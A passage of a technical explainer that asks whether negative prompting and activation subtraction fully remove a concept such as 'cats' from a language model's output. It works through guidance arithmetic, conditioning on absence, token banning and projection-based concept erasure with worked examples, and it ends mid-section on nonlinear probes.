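# Do negative prompts and activation subtraction fully remove a concept from a language model's output?

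## What counts as removing a concept, and two ways of subtracting one

Negative prompts and activation subtraction are two ways to keep a chosen concept, called the *target concept*, out of a language model's text without retraining the model. The target can be a topic such as cats, a mood such as anger or a habit such as flattery. Both methods work while the model runs. With a negative prompt, the model makes a second set of predictions from a description of the target, and the software subtracts those from the ordinary predictions. Activation subtraction acts earlier, subtracting a pattern of numbers associated with the target from the model's intermediate calculations. Whether either method removes the target completely depends a good deal on what "remove" means.

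Take someone who wants a language model to write a short guide to choosing a pet, with no cats in it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates which token comes next. Given "The most popular pet is the", it produces a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary held only "dog", "cat" and "rabbit", with logits of 5, 4.6 and 2, the probabilities would be about 58%, 39% and 3%. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It generates the whole guide this way, so cats could come up at any step.

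A language model turns tokens into logits by passing them through a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a long list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta). In each layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list instead of replacing it, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the *residual stream*. Its value for one token at one layer is an *activation*. After the last layer, a final matrix multiplication converts the last token's activation into logits.

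These matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every text, while the model computes new activations for each text it reads.

### Concepts as directions

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many researchers think that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and that moving the point along this direction makes the concept more or less present. In the classic example, which uses the word vectors of older systems, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generalized this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describing an activation as a sum of the directions for every feature of the input, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these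 directions to sliders that the model adjusts as it processes an input. If there is a slider for cats, activation subtraction roughly amounts to pushing it down.

Most of a network's arithmetic is linear (multiplying by matrices and adding), so Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are the natural way for it to store concepts. They also showed, in very small networks, that a model can hold more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other, though this causes some interference between features. Changing the activations along the cat direction may therefore slightly change a few other features.

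The evidence that real language models represent concepts as directions is good for some concepts and poor for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective and flattery, among others. Turning up a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made its answers drift towards the bridge. But the days of the week lie on a circle in the models that researchers examined. A circle needs two dimensions, so removing any single direction would leave part of it behind. The relation between a country and its capital is linear in two models where the relation between a company and its chief executive is not, and the difference seems to correlate with how often the two names occur together in the training data.

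How a concept is described affects how well a classifier can detect it. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, classifiers looking for "black" and "white" stones were right 62–75% of the time, while those looking for "my" and "your" stones reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction only makes sense for a particular model, layer, concept and set of test data. The success of the Golden Gate Bridge direction therefore doesn't establish that there is a cat direction, which has to be measured in the model in question. Much of the literature nonetheless takes directions as a working assumption and uses them without this check.

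### The two methods

Negative prompting comes from *classifier-free guidance*, a method that began in image generation. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) describes the method for diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up step by step until a picture appears. At every step, the model made two predictions, one with a label such as "malamute" and one with no label, and the sampling rule exaggerated the difference between them. This improved the pictures' quality but reduced their variety. People who used image generators later replaced the missing label with a description of what they did not want, such as "bad hands" or "low resolution". That description is called a *negative prompt*. This report covers the use of the same technique on text.

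Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied both ideas to language models, doing the subtraction on the logits. Image generators need special training before guidance works, but a language model can already predict text with or without a given prompt, so the method worked on existing models without retraining. For the pet guide, the ordinary prompt would be "Write a short guide to choosing a pet" and the negative prompt might be "Write a short guide to choosing a cat". At every step the model runs twice, once on each prompt followed by the guide so far. Tokens that are more likely after the cat prompt than after the pet prompt lose score, by an amount that depends on the *guidance scale*, γ. The software then draws one token and appends it to both texts. Classifier-free guidance used to push away from a negative prompt is *negative guidance*.

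Sanchez and colleagues brought negative prompts to language models as a way to strengthen something wanted. Their negative prompt was a chatbot's default instruction, and their ordinary prompt was an edited version that asked for, say, a sad response. Subtracting the default from the edited version emphasized the sadness. This does not show that the method is equally good at keeping something out.

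Activation subtraction is a variant of activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), the expanded version of their paper, describes the method. A researcher runs the model on two short texts that differ in the concept, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations at one layer. The researcher subtracts one set of activations from the other, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the residual stream at that layer while the model writes something else. The remaining layers then process the altered activations. The two texts form a *contrast pair*, and the difference between their activations estimates the *concept direction*. One of the paper's pairs was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". With "cats" in place of "weddings",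 and the vector subtracted instead of added, the same method would apply to the pet guide.

A single pair gives only a rough estimate. Contrastive activation addition, introduced later in 2023, averages the difference over dozens of pairs. Each pair is a multiple-choice question with two different answers filled in, one that shows the trait (flattery, for instance) and one that does not. Averaging reduces the effect of quirks in individual questions, but it doesn't remove anything that accompanies the trait in all of them. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction from a limited set of pairs may include other factors that occur together with the target. For cats, one likely factor is "animal", a *shared feature* that is also active for dogs.

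The two ways of subtracting a concept's direction differ in how much they remove. *Constant subtraction* removes the same amount from every activation, while *projection removal* removes exactly as much of the direction as each activation contains.

### Three meanings of "removed"

In the everyday sense, a concept has been removed if it does not appear in the output, but this leaves open what counts as an appearance. A guide could avoid the word "cat" and still recommend a scratching post and a litter tray. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes a kitchen without mentioning knives, yet keeps returning to cutting boards and chopping. Removal can also go too far. A guide that avoids cats by avoiding all animals, and suggests a houseplant instead, has removed the target but caused *collateral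 damage*, the loss or change of content that was not the target.

A stricter standard requires that the concept no longer be readable from the model's activations. Researchers usually test this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to tell from activations whether a concept is present. A probe can still detect cats when the text doesn't mention them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that how much information about a sensitive answer shows in the output depends on the decoder, the part of the model that turns its internal state into words. A decoder can be made to reveal almost none of that information, but how much remains in the internal state depends only on the layers before the decoder.

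Negative guidance illustrates this split. It changes the logits, after the last layer has finished, so the activations for any given text are the same as they would be without it. They can change only indirectly, because the guide now contains different words. Activation subtraction changes the activations themselves, so it might meet the stricter standard.

A simple probe can miss a concept that is still present in a form the probe cannot decode, such as the circle of weekdays. It can also detect a concept that the model isn't using. Lee and colleagues distinguish between claiming that a feature can be decoded from the activations and claiming that the model's later computation relies on it. Only an intervention, such as changing the feature and observing the output, can establish reliance.

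In the strictest sense, removing a concept means that the model no longer has it at all. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper about the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues for reserving the term for a precise version of this. Researchers would specify the training data to forget, then compare the treated model with one that never trained on it. For cats, that would mean retraining a model from scratch without any texts about cats, and someone would have to decide whether texts about lions and Egyptian gods count.

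Neither negative guidance nor activation subtraction attempts this. Both leave the weights unchanged, and when the user switches the method off, the model writes about cats as readily as before. Yoon and colleagues describe interventions of this kind, including subtraction between logits during generation, as external filters. Methods that do change the weights also have trouble removing a concept. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, draw nearly the same three-way distinction, between suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representation and true forgetting, and found that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieved true forgetting. For image generators, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) likewise separates methods that steer the model away from a concept from methods that destroy its knowledge of it.

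What remains open for the two subtraction methods is how completely they clear the output, and the activations, while they are switched on.

### Telling the model not to mention it

The obvious alternative is to write "do not mention cats" in the prompt. *SoK* (2025), a survey of machine unlearning, notes that suppression can act on a model's input, hidden state or logits. An instruction changes the input, activation subtraction changes the hidden state, and negative guidance changes the logits.

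An instruction relies on the model to understand and follow it, and it keeps the forbidden word in the model's context for the rest of the text. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how often such instructions fail in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Rana gave the model 2,500 questions with one natural single-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The model used the word anyway in 5% of samples when it had originally given the word a probability below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more.

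Naming a word in an instruction to avoid it can also make models more likely to produce it, according to *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025). Rana's results suggest that this is the exception. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, and most failures looked more like a lack of suppression. The test was also hard, because the model had to answer in one word and was told not to use the best one. A model writing a page about pets has many other things to say, so I'd expect the instruction to fail less often there.

 

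A response that avoids a concept also doesn't show that the concept is absent from the model's activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati told Llama-3.1-8B to avoid various concepts, discarded every response that named the concept, and applied probes to the activations from the rest. The concepts were easier to detect there than in activations from matched prompts that never mentioned them. Part of this is unsurprising, because some of their measurements averaged over all the tokens, including the ones that named the concept. At the last token alone, the effect was smaller, peaked in the first few layers and then faded.

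The subtraction methods avoid this problem. In negative guidance, the word "cat" appears only in the second run, not in the run on the ordinary prompt. Activation subtraction adds no text to the prompt. Both can also be adjusted in small steps, through γ or the strength of the vector, whereas an instruction is either there or not. Their drawback is that they apply the same arithmetic wherever they are switched on, while a model following an instruction can infer that a warning about cat allergies is probably unwelcome too, or that "catalogue" is harmless.

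The approaches can also overlap. Someone could use "Write a guide to choosing a pet and do not mention cats" as the ordinary prompt, and the same request without the ban as the negative prompt. Guidance would then exaggerate the effect of the ban, much as Sanchez and colleagues did with their sad chatbot, but the ordinary prompt would again contain the forbidden word.

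## What negative guidance does to probabilities

Negative guidance applies one formula to two lists of probabilities, so we can answer part of the question with arithmetic alone. The formula can make an unwanted token very unlikely but never impossible. It also changes the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the target.

### The rule for language models

For each possible next token w, Sanchez and colleagues combine the predictions from the ordinary prompt (the positive prompt) and the negative prompt like this:

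log p̂(w) = log p(w | negative) + γ [log p(w | positive) − log p(w | negative)]

Here p(w | positive) is the probability of the token w given the positive prompt and the text so far, and p̂(w) is its score after guidance. The rule starts at the negative prompt's prediction and moves towards the positive prompt's as γ increases. At γ = 0, the model follows the negative prompt. At γ = 1, it follows the positive prompt, and the negative prompt has no effect. Suppression begins above γ = 1, where the rule moves past the positive prompt's prediction. Some papers use a scale equal to γ − 1, often written s or λ.

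Undoing the logarithms gives each token a weight:

p(w | positive)^γ / p(w | negative)^(γ−1)

Each token's weight equals its ordinary probability, p(w | positive), multiplied by the ratio p(w | positive) / p(w | negative) raised to the power γ − 1. The software then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights so that they add up to 1. If "cat" is half as likely after the pet prompt as after the cat prompt, then at γ = 3 the rule multiplies its probability by (1/2)², or a quarter, before this division.

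This multiplier is never zero, because softmax gives every token a positive probability and dividing one positive number by another gives a positive number. The model can therefore still produce any token it could produce before guidance, unless rounding in the computer's arithmetic turns a very small probability into zero.

A token that is equally likely after both prompts has a multiplier of 1 at any γ, so its share shrinks only if other tokens gain weight. This matters when the preceding text makes the target almost inevitable. Suppose the guide has reached "Siamese, Persian and other breeds of", where "cat" has a probability of 98% after the pet prompt and 99% after the cat prompt, and one other token takes the rest. At γ = 3, "cat" still has a probability of 92%.

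If the two prompts are identical, every multiplier is 1 and guidance has no effect. Otherwise, the rule suppresses whatever the negative prompt makes more likely, which may not be the target. If the cat prompt led the model to write "kitten" where the pet prompt led it to write "cat", guidance would make "cat" more likely. The two prompts behind the sad chatbot isolated the sadness fairly well because they differed only in the kind of response they asked for, whereas prompts for a cat guide and a pet guide differ in more ways.

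The rule is easy to try because, as Sanchez and colleagues report, two popular open-source tools for running language models, Hugging Face's software library and llama.cpp, have adopted it. But using it nearly doubles the computation, and *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that guidance is still not widely used with language models.

### Cats, pets and dogs

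Suppose the next token can only be "cat", "pet" or "dog". After the positive prompt their probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, and after the negative prompt they are 80%, 15% and 5%. The last column of the table gives the chance of drawing "cat" at least once in 100 independent draws.

| γ | cat | pet | dog | at least one "cat" in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no suppression) | 40% | 30% | 30% | almost 100% |
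| 1.5 | 19.6% | 29.4% | 51.0% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.9% | 89.3% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 1.2% | 98.8% | 0.6% |

At γ = 3 the weights are 0.1 for "cat" (0.4³ / 0.8²), 1.2 for "pet" and 10.8 for "dog". Dividing by their sum, 12.1, lowers the probability of "cat" at a single step from 40% to under 1%. But a guide of a few hundred words requires many draws, and over 100 draws at this probability, "cat" is slightly more likely than not to appear at least once.

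The 56% only illustrates how small probabilities add up, because it assumes independent draws from the same three probabilities. In real text, "cat" is a very unlikely next word at most steps, with or without guidance, and a natural one at a few. Once "cat" appears in the guide, it is also more likely to appear again, because both runs then have it in their input and their predictions about cats move closer together.

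Each increase of 1 in γ divides the odds of "cat" against "dog" by 12, so the user can make "cat" as rare as they like in this example. But raising γ also makes the harmless word "pet" rarer. "Pet" is twice as likely after the positive prompt as after the negative one, so its weight rises. Its probability still falls because "dog" is six times as likely after the positive prompt, so the weight of "dog" rises faster. By γ = 5, a model writing a guide to choosing a pet almost never uses the word "pet".

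High values of γ can also make nonsense tokens likely. A token might be implausible after either prompt, with a probability of 0.1% after the pet prompt and 0.001% after the cat prompt. The ratio of these probabilities is 100, so at γ = 3 the token's weight is 0.001 × 100², or 10. That is nearly the weight of "dog", so the model would write the nonsense token about 45% of the time.

*Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which subtracts a small model's predictions from a larger model's, describes the same problem and gives "Net-Message" as an example of an implausible token that can get a high score. Its solution is a cut-off that keeps only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the larger model's most probable token and gives the others a probability of exactly zero. *PromptCD* (2026) uses this kind of cut-off when subtracting a negative prompt. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025)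 adds one to the rule of Sanchez and colleagues. The paper acknowledges that the cut-off departs from the rule's probabilistic interpretation but finds that it works well in practice.

Some versions of negative guidance set some tokens' probabilities to zero, but these are the wrong tokens for removing a concept. The cut-off depends only on the positive prompt. In the example, it would exclude every token below 4%, including the nonsense token, but always keep "cat", which is the most likely token at 40%.

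### What conditioning on absence would look like

Imagine every guide that the model might write after the pet prompt, each with its own probability. To remove cats completely, someone could discard every guide that contains them and leave the relative probabilities of the rest alone. In symbols, with x for a text and c for the target concept:

p(x | not c) ∝ p(x) (1 − p(c | x))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", p(x) is the probability of the text, and p(c | x) is the probability that the text contains the concept. This formula is what conditioning on the concept's absence means in probability theory.

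Negative guidance uses a different weight. Suppose the negative prompt did its job perfectly, and led the model to write exactly those pet guides that contain cats, in the right proportions. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of a text's probability after the positive prompt to its probability after the negative prompt is then proportional to 1 / p(c | x). Writing λ for γ − 1, the weight of a whole text becomes:

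p(x) p(c | x)^(−λ)

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues compared the two formulas for image generators in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024). The next table shows the factor by which each formula multiplies the probability of a text when λ = 2 (that is, γ = 3).

| Probability that the text contains the concept | Conditioning on absence | Negative guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
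| 50% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 1,000,000 |

Only the ratios within a column matter. Conditioning on the absence of cats gives zero probability to a text that certainly contains them. Negative guidance divides that text's probability by 10,000 relative to a text with a 1% chance of containing cats. This makes the text less likely but not impossible, because the factor is finite. If the model originally gave the cat text 10,000 times the probability of the other, the two would end up equally likely.

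The formulas also disagree at the bottom of the table. Conditioning on absence treats a guide with a 1% chance of containing cats almost identically to one with a 0.1% chance, while negative guidance favours the second by 100 to 1. Negative guidance still penalises slight associations when there is almost nothing left to remove. This is why "pet", which is mildly associated with cats, loses to "dog", which is hardly associated with them at all, in the example.

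To compare guidance with conditioning on absence, suppose that half of the guides the model would write contain cats, and that the negative prompt describes exactly that half. The positive prompt's prediction is then the average of the predictions for guides with and without cats. The prediction for guides without cats is therefore twice the positive prompt's probability minus the negative prompt's, which gives 0% for "cat" (2 × 40 − 80), 45% for "pet" and 55% for "dog". Guidance at γ = 3 gave 0.8%, 9.9% and 89.3%, so it removed less of "cat" and distorted the balance between "pet" and "dog" far more.

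This calculation also requires the share of guides that contain cats, which the two predictions don't provide. If the share were a quarter, the calculation would give "cat" 27%, "pet" 35% and "dog" 38%. The 27% for "cat" would mean that the word also appears in guides that don't count as containing the concept, perhaps in a passing remark. If the share were 60%, the probability of "cat" would be negative, which is impossible. Real prompts can easily produce such contradictions, because a model asked for a cat guide doesn't sample at random from the pet guides that mention cats.

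### Dynamic Negative Guidance

Koulischer and colleagues used this comparison to develop a correction, *Dynamic Negative Guidance*, which varies the strength of the guidance according to how likely the image is to contain the unwanted concept.

At each step, a diffusion model adjusts the whole image in the direction that makes it more probable. To condition on absence, it should also move in the direction that raises log(1 − p(c | x)). Mathematically, that direction is the gradient, written ∇, and the chain rule from calculus gives:

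∇ log(1 − p(c | x)) = − [p(c | x) / (1 − p(c | x))] ∇ log p(c | x)

The last part, ∇ log p(c | x), is the difference between the model's predictions with and without the unwanted concept. Ordinary negative prompting subtracts the same difference, so its direction was right all along. Its strength was wrong. Instead of a constant λ, the formula calls for:

λ(x) = λ₀ p(c | x) / (1 − p(c | x))

The guidance strength is the odds that the concept is present, multiplied by an adjustable constant λ₀, which is 1 for exact conditioning. With λ₀ at 1, a 1% chance that the concept is present gives a strength of about 0.01, so the push almost disappears. The strength is 1 at 50% and 99 at 99%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%. A constant strength has the opposite effect. Koulischer and colleagues plotted the forces in a simple two-dimensional case and found that ordinary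 negative prompting pushed weakly near the unwanted point and strongly far from it. They caution against reading too much into such simple pictures, since negative prompts are useful in practice.

The correction depends on knowing p(c | x) while the image is still mostly noise. Koulischer and colleagues start with an estimate set in advance and update it at every step. The model predicts the next, cleaner image twice, once with the unwanted concept and once without it. The estimate rises if the image the generator actually produces is closer to the prediction with the concept, and falls if it is closer to the other.

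The raw updates against the concept tend to be much larger than those for it, because a model that can only draw cats is very bad at cleaning up a noisy picture of a truck. Koulischer and colleagues therefore shrink the updates to about a fifth of their size, add a small bias towards presence, and clamp the estimate between a minimum and a maximum. Because the clamp limits the strength, the practical version loses the exact zero that motivated the formula.

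Using the exact value of p(c | x), which can be calculated in a one-dimensional example, the dynamic method reproduced the intended distribution, while ordinary negative prompting failed completely. In tests on two standard sets of small images, a second model trained only on one class, such as airplanes, guided a general model away from that class. At the settings that let through the fewest images of the unwanted class, the dynamic method kept the remaining classes better balanced and the images more realistic than constant guidance did.

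They also tested five prompts on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. One prompt asked for an English breakfast, which implies an egg without mentioning it, and the negative prompt was "egg". When they used an unrelated negative prompt instead, such as a view of a skyline, the dynamic method left the picture nearly unchanged, while constant guidance altered details such as a teacup. This is good evidence that the method avoids needless damage, but it is weak evidence about removal because nobody ran a classifier over the Stable Diffusion pictures to check whether the eggs had gone.

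Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, criticize the method on two grounds. First, when the estimate is near 100%, a small error changes the strength greatly. An estimate of 99% gives a strength of 99, while 99.9% gives 999. Second, they argue that "not c" is poorly defined for free-form prompts. With ten labelled classes, "not an airplane" means one of the other nine, but "everything except Van Gogh's style" isn't a category that a model has learned to predict. Their alternative method scores how present the concept is and changes the prediction only when the score is above a chosen threshold. It then subtracts just enough to bring the score back down to the threshold, though they found that subtracting more worked better. This is more stable, but it aims for a low level of the concept instead of its absence.

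Both methods were built for images, and Koulischer and colleagues ran no tests on text. A language model could keep a similar running estimate by comparing how well the two prompts predict each new token. The estimate would still require a starting guess and a negative prompt that accurately describes the texts to exclude.

### Reweighting tokens is not the same as reweighting texts

The comparison with conditioning on absence was based on reweighting whole texts. In a language model, guidance reweights one token at a time, which gives a different result.

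The difference comes from the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Call the sum of the weights at a given step Z. In the example with cats, pets and dogs, Z was 12.1 at γ = 3, and where the two prompts agree completely it is 1. The probability of a whole text under token-by-token guidance is:

[p(text | positive)^γ / p(text | negative)^(γ−1)] / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Reweighting whole texts would divide every text's weight by the same number. Here the divisor is a product of Zs that varies from text to text, because each Z depends on the words chosen so far. Sanchez and colleagues go from the token formula to the whole-text formula through a chain of ∝ signs, which treats this product as a constant. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Progress by Pieces* for image generators that work token by token, shortly after noting that the equivalent claim about diffusion models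 is generally wrong.

A two-word text shows how reweighting whole texts and guiding token by token can affect a concept differently. Suppose the first word is "Independent" or "Loyal", each with a probability of 50% after either prompt. "Independent" is always followed by "cats". "Loyal" is always followed by "dogs" after the pet prompt, and by "dogs" or "cats" with equal probability after the cat prompt. With γ = 3, reweighting whole texts gives "Independent cats" a weight of 0.5 and "Loyal dogs" a weight of 2, so cats appear 20% of the time. Token-by-token guidance doesn't change the first word's probabilities, because they are the same after both prompts. Since only "cats" can follow "Independent", cats still appear 50% of the time, as they do without guidance.

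The rule can't lower a harmless word's probability on the grounds that the word is likely to lead to the unwanted concept. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, make this point about a simpler operation, raising the probabilities from a single prompt to a power. They call it a common misconception that applying the power to each token is the same as applying it to whole texts. The token-by-token version adds up the probabilities of all possible continuations of a word before applying the power, so it discards the information about which continuations were likely. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same result from the fact that the divisors vary, and the proof also applies to guidance, which uses a ratio of two powers.

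The gap between whole-text and token-by-token scoring can be large in real models. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who fit both. They scored 200 completions with each method and compared the scores with the probabilities after the explicit prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-text scores and only 0.090 for the token-by-token scores. Token-by-token scoring favoured bland answers like "a great guy", which begin with words that suit both prompts, over "Carl Sagan". Negative guidance divides probabilities instead of multiplying them, so the size of the gap could be quite different, but the cause is the same.

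*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) shows that guidance in diffusion models doesn't sample from the reweighted distribution either, even though these models adjust the whole image at once. For models that fill in masked tokens, *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an example where the sampled distribution differs from the reweighted one at every guidance strength above zero.

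An exact token-by-token method exists in theory. It would weight each candidate token by the average score of all the texts that could follow it, as Loula, LeBrun and colleagues explain in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025). In the cat example, that average is the probability that the rest of the guide will be free of cats. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible because there are too many possible continuations.

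A much simpler method for a yes-or-no requirement is to generate a complete guide, check it, and start again if it contains a cat. Loula and colleagues point out that this samples from exactly the right distribution. It takes two attempts on average if half the guides pass, but a thousand if only one in a thousand does. It also depends on the checker recognizing every cat.

### Banning tokens

Setting a token's logit to minus infinity gives it a probability of exactly zero, since the exponential of minus infinity is zero. If the software does this to the token "cat" at every step, the model will never produce that token.

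Ordinary sampling settings can have the same effect at particular steps. Many systems keep only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95%. In the example at γ = 3, "dog" and "pet" together have 99.2%, so applying this filter after guidance would eliminate "cat". Guidance and filtering together therefore do better than the 56% in the table. At γ = 1.5, however, "dog" and "pet" reach only 80%, so "cat" stays in. It also stays in after "Siamese, Persian and other breeds of", where guidance left it at 92%.

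A model can still write a word after its token is banned. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "cat" with a space before it, with a capital letter and in the plural, and a model can also assemble the word from smaller pieces such as "c" and "at". Because different token sequences can spell the same string, Chan and colleagues have to add up the probabilities of all of them when they combine models that have different vocabularies. Banning the pieces as well would stop the model from writing many unrelated words.

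Someone could instead check the text at each step and ban every spelling of the string. The model could still write "feline", "tabby" or "the animal that purrs". A longer list of banned words would still miss any description that a reader would understand as being about cats but that nobody thought to include.

Banning tokens also changes the relative probabilities of the texts that remain. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) shows that this happens when tokens are discarded and the rest rescaled at each step, but not when the probabilities of whole texts are rescaled once. Loula and colleagues describe how such step-by-step constraints can lead a model to a partial text that it can't complete well. For example, if the guide already reads "The pet most likely to use a litter tray is the", it is too late for a ban on "cat" to change the subject, and the model has to choose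 between "feline" and a false statement about dogs.

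## What subtracting a direction does to activations

Unlike negative guidance, activation subtraction changes activations that later layers still process, so its effect on the output depends on those layers. We can still use algebra to determine how much of the concept remains in the changed activations. Subtracting a constant vector removes none of it. Projection removal can prevent the simplest kind of probe from detecting the concept, but more flexible probes may still find it.

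### The two operations

Both operations start from the same estimate of the concept direction:

v = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it)

Here h is an activation at one chosen layer. Constant subtraction replaces every activation with

h − αv

where the user chooses the strength α. Projection removal replaces it with

h − (h · v̂) v̂

where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1. The dot product h · v̂, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, measures how far the activation extends along the concept direction. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, treat both as special cases of one family of edits and give projection removal a strength of its own, β, which multiplies the part after the minus sign.

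Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x and y. The average activation is (3, 1) for texts about cats and (1, 1) for other texts. Then v is (2, 0) and v̂ is (1, 0).

Constant subtraction with α = 1 moves the average cat text to (1, 1), where the average cat-free text used to be. For a text about cats, this is what the user wanted. But it also moves the average cat-free text to (−1, 1), past the neutral point. The gap between the two averages stays at 2 whatever the value of α, because both averages move by the same amount.

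Projection removal sets x to 0 in every activation, so both averages end up at (0, 1) and the gap closes.

### Why constant subtraction destroys no information

Anyone who knows α and v can undo constant subtraction by adding αv back, and a linear probe can be retrained to do the same. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, adds a constant, and detects the concept if the result is above zero. In the example, the probe "x − 2" gives the average cat text a score of 1 and the average cat-free text a score of −1. After the subtraction, it gives them −1 and −3, so it detects cats in neither. Retrained on the altered activations, the probe would become "x", which gives every text its original score.

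The argument applies to any classifier, because adding αv back can be its first step. Someone who tested constant subtraction with the old probe would conclude that it had removed the concept of cats, but a retrained probe would show that all the information was still there.

Projection removal can't be undone in this way, because once x is 0, you can't tell from x whether it was 3 or 1. But this is true only when the strength β is exactly 1. At β = 0.9, the averages have x values of 0.3 and 0.1, and a retrained probe can recover the originals by multiplying by ten. At β = 2, the x values are −3 and −1, which are the originals with their signs flipped.

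Gaintseva and colleagues set the subtraction strength β to 2 to swap one concept for another. When they used this setting to turn horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator, prompts for horses produced motorcycles, but prompts for motorcycles also produced horses. SDXL still distinguished the two kinds of prompt but exchanged their outputs. Raising the strength above 1 therefore brings the concept back with the opposite sign.

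### How later layers respond to a shift

Subtracting a constant vector can still change the output, because the later layers aren't retrained. A unit in a feed-forward layer takes a weighted sum of the activation and passes on little or nothing when that sum is below a threshold set during training. The subtraction can change the sum without changing the threshold, so it can change what the unit passes on.

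A unit might fire and raise the logit of "cat" when x, the activation's component along the subtracted direction, is above 2. If x is 3 on the average cat text, the unit fires. If the subtraction lowers x to 1, the unit stays off and no longer raises the logit, even though a retrained probe could detect the concept as accurately as before.

A unit that fires when x is above 0 changes in the opposite way. Before the subtraction, it fired on both averages, so it didn't distinguish them. Afterward, it fires only on the cat text, so it now detects cats. The same shift can stop some units from responding to a concept and make others start. The altered activation also stays in the residual stream, where every later layer can use what it contains. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much less the target appears in the text.

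Subtracting a concept's direction from text that doesn't contain the concept pushes the activations past neutral, which can also do damage. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, measured a similar effect by adding vectors to a small Llama chat model to encourage seven behaviours, such as refusing requests. On test questions where the model already favoured the desired answer, adding the mean difference made that answer less likely for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. The activations on those questions were already where the vector was supposed to move the others, and adding it moved them somewhere else. Subtracting the cat direction from a paragraph about goldfish would likewise shift activations that already lack the concept, so similar damage is plausible.

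### What equal averages guarantee

In the example, projection removal made the average activation the same for texts with the concept and texts without it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that this equality is both necessary and sufficient to hide a concept from every linear probe.

Here, a concept is "hidden" if no linear probe achieves a lower average loss than a constant guess, which ignores the activation and gives every text the same score. The loss is a number that measures how bad a probe's predictions are, and training a probe means minimizing it. The theorem covers every convex loss, including cross-entropy, the usual choice.

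If two groups of texts have the same average activation, no linear probe can distinguish them with a lower average convex loss than the best constant guess. A linear probe's average score over a group equals its score at the group's average activation, so both groups get the same average score. Because the loss is convex, replacing each text's score with its group's average can't increase the average loss. After this replacement, every text has the same score, which amounts to a constant guess.

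Conversely, if the means differ, some linear probe beats the constant guess. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, shows in a blog post that any direction with a positive dot product with v works, given a suitable scale and the right added constant.

Constant subtraction therefore fails this test at every strength, while projection removal passes if v is the exact difference of means for the texts in question. Belrose and colleagues point out that an earlier method, Mean Projection, already did this, though its inventors had not proved the guarantee.

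Removing a concept with more than two categories can require removing more than one direction, up to one fewer than the number of categories. For 18 parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions from BERT, an older language model. A rival method repeatedly trains a probe and removes the directions it finds. After 20 rounds, it had removed 360 dimensions, and probes could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. For the days of the week, the theorem would require removing at most six directions.

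### What a linear probe misses

Now suppose that y is −1 in half of the texts about cats and 3 in the other half, while it is always 1 in texts without cats. This could happen if y tracks tone and people who write about cats tend to be either very fond of them or very hostile.

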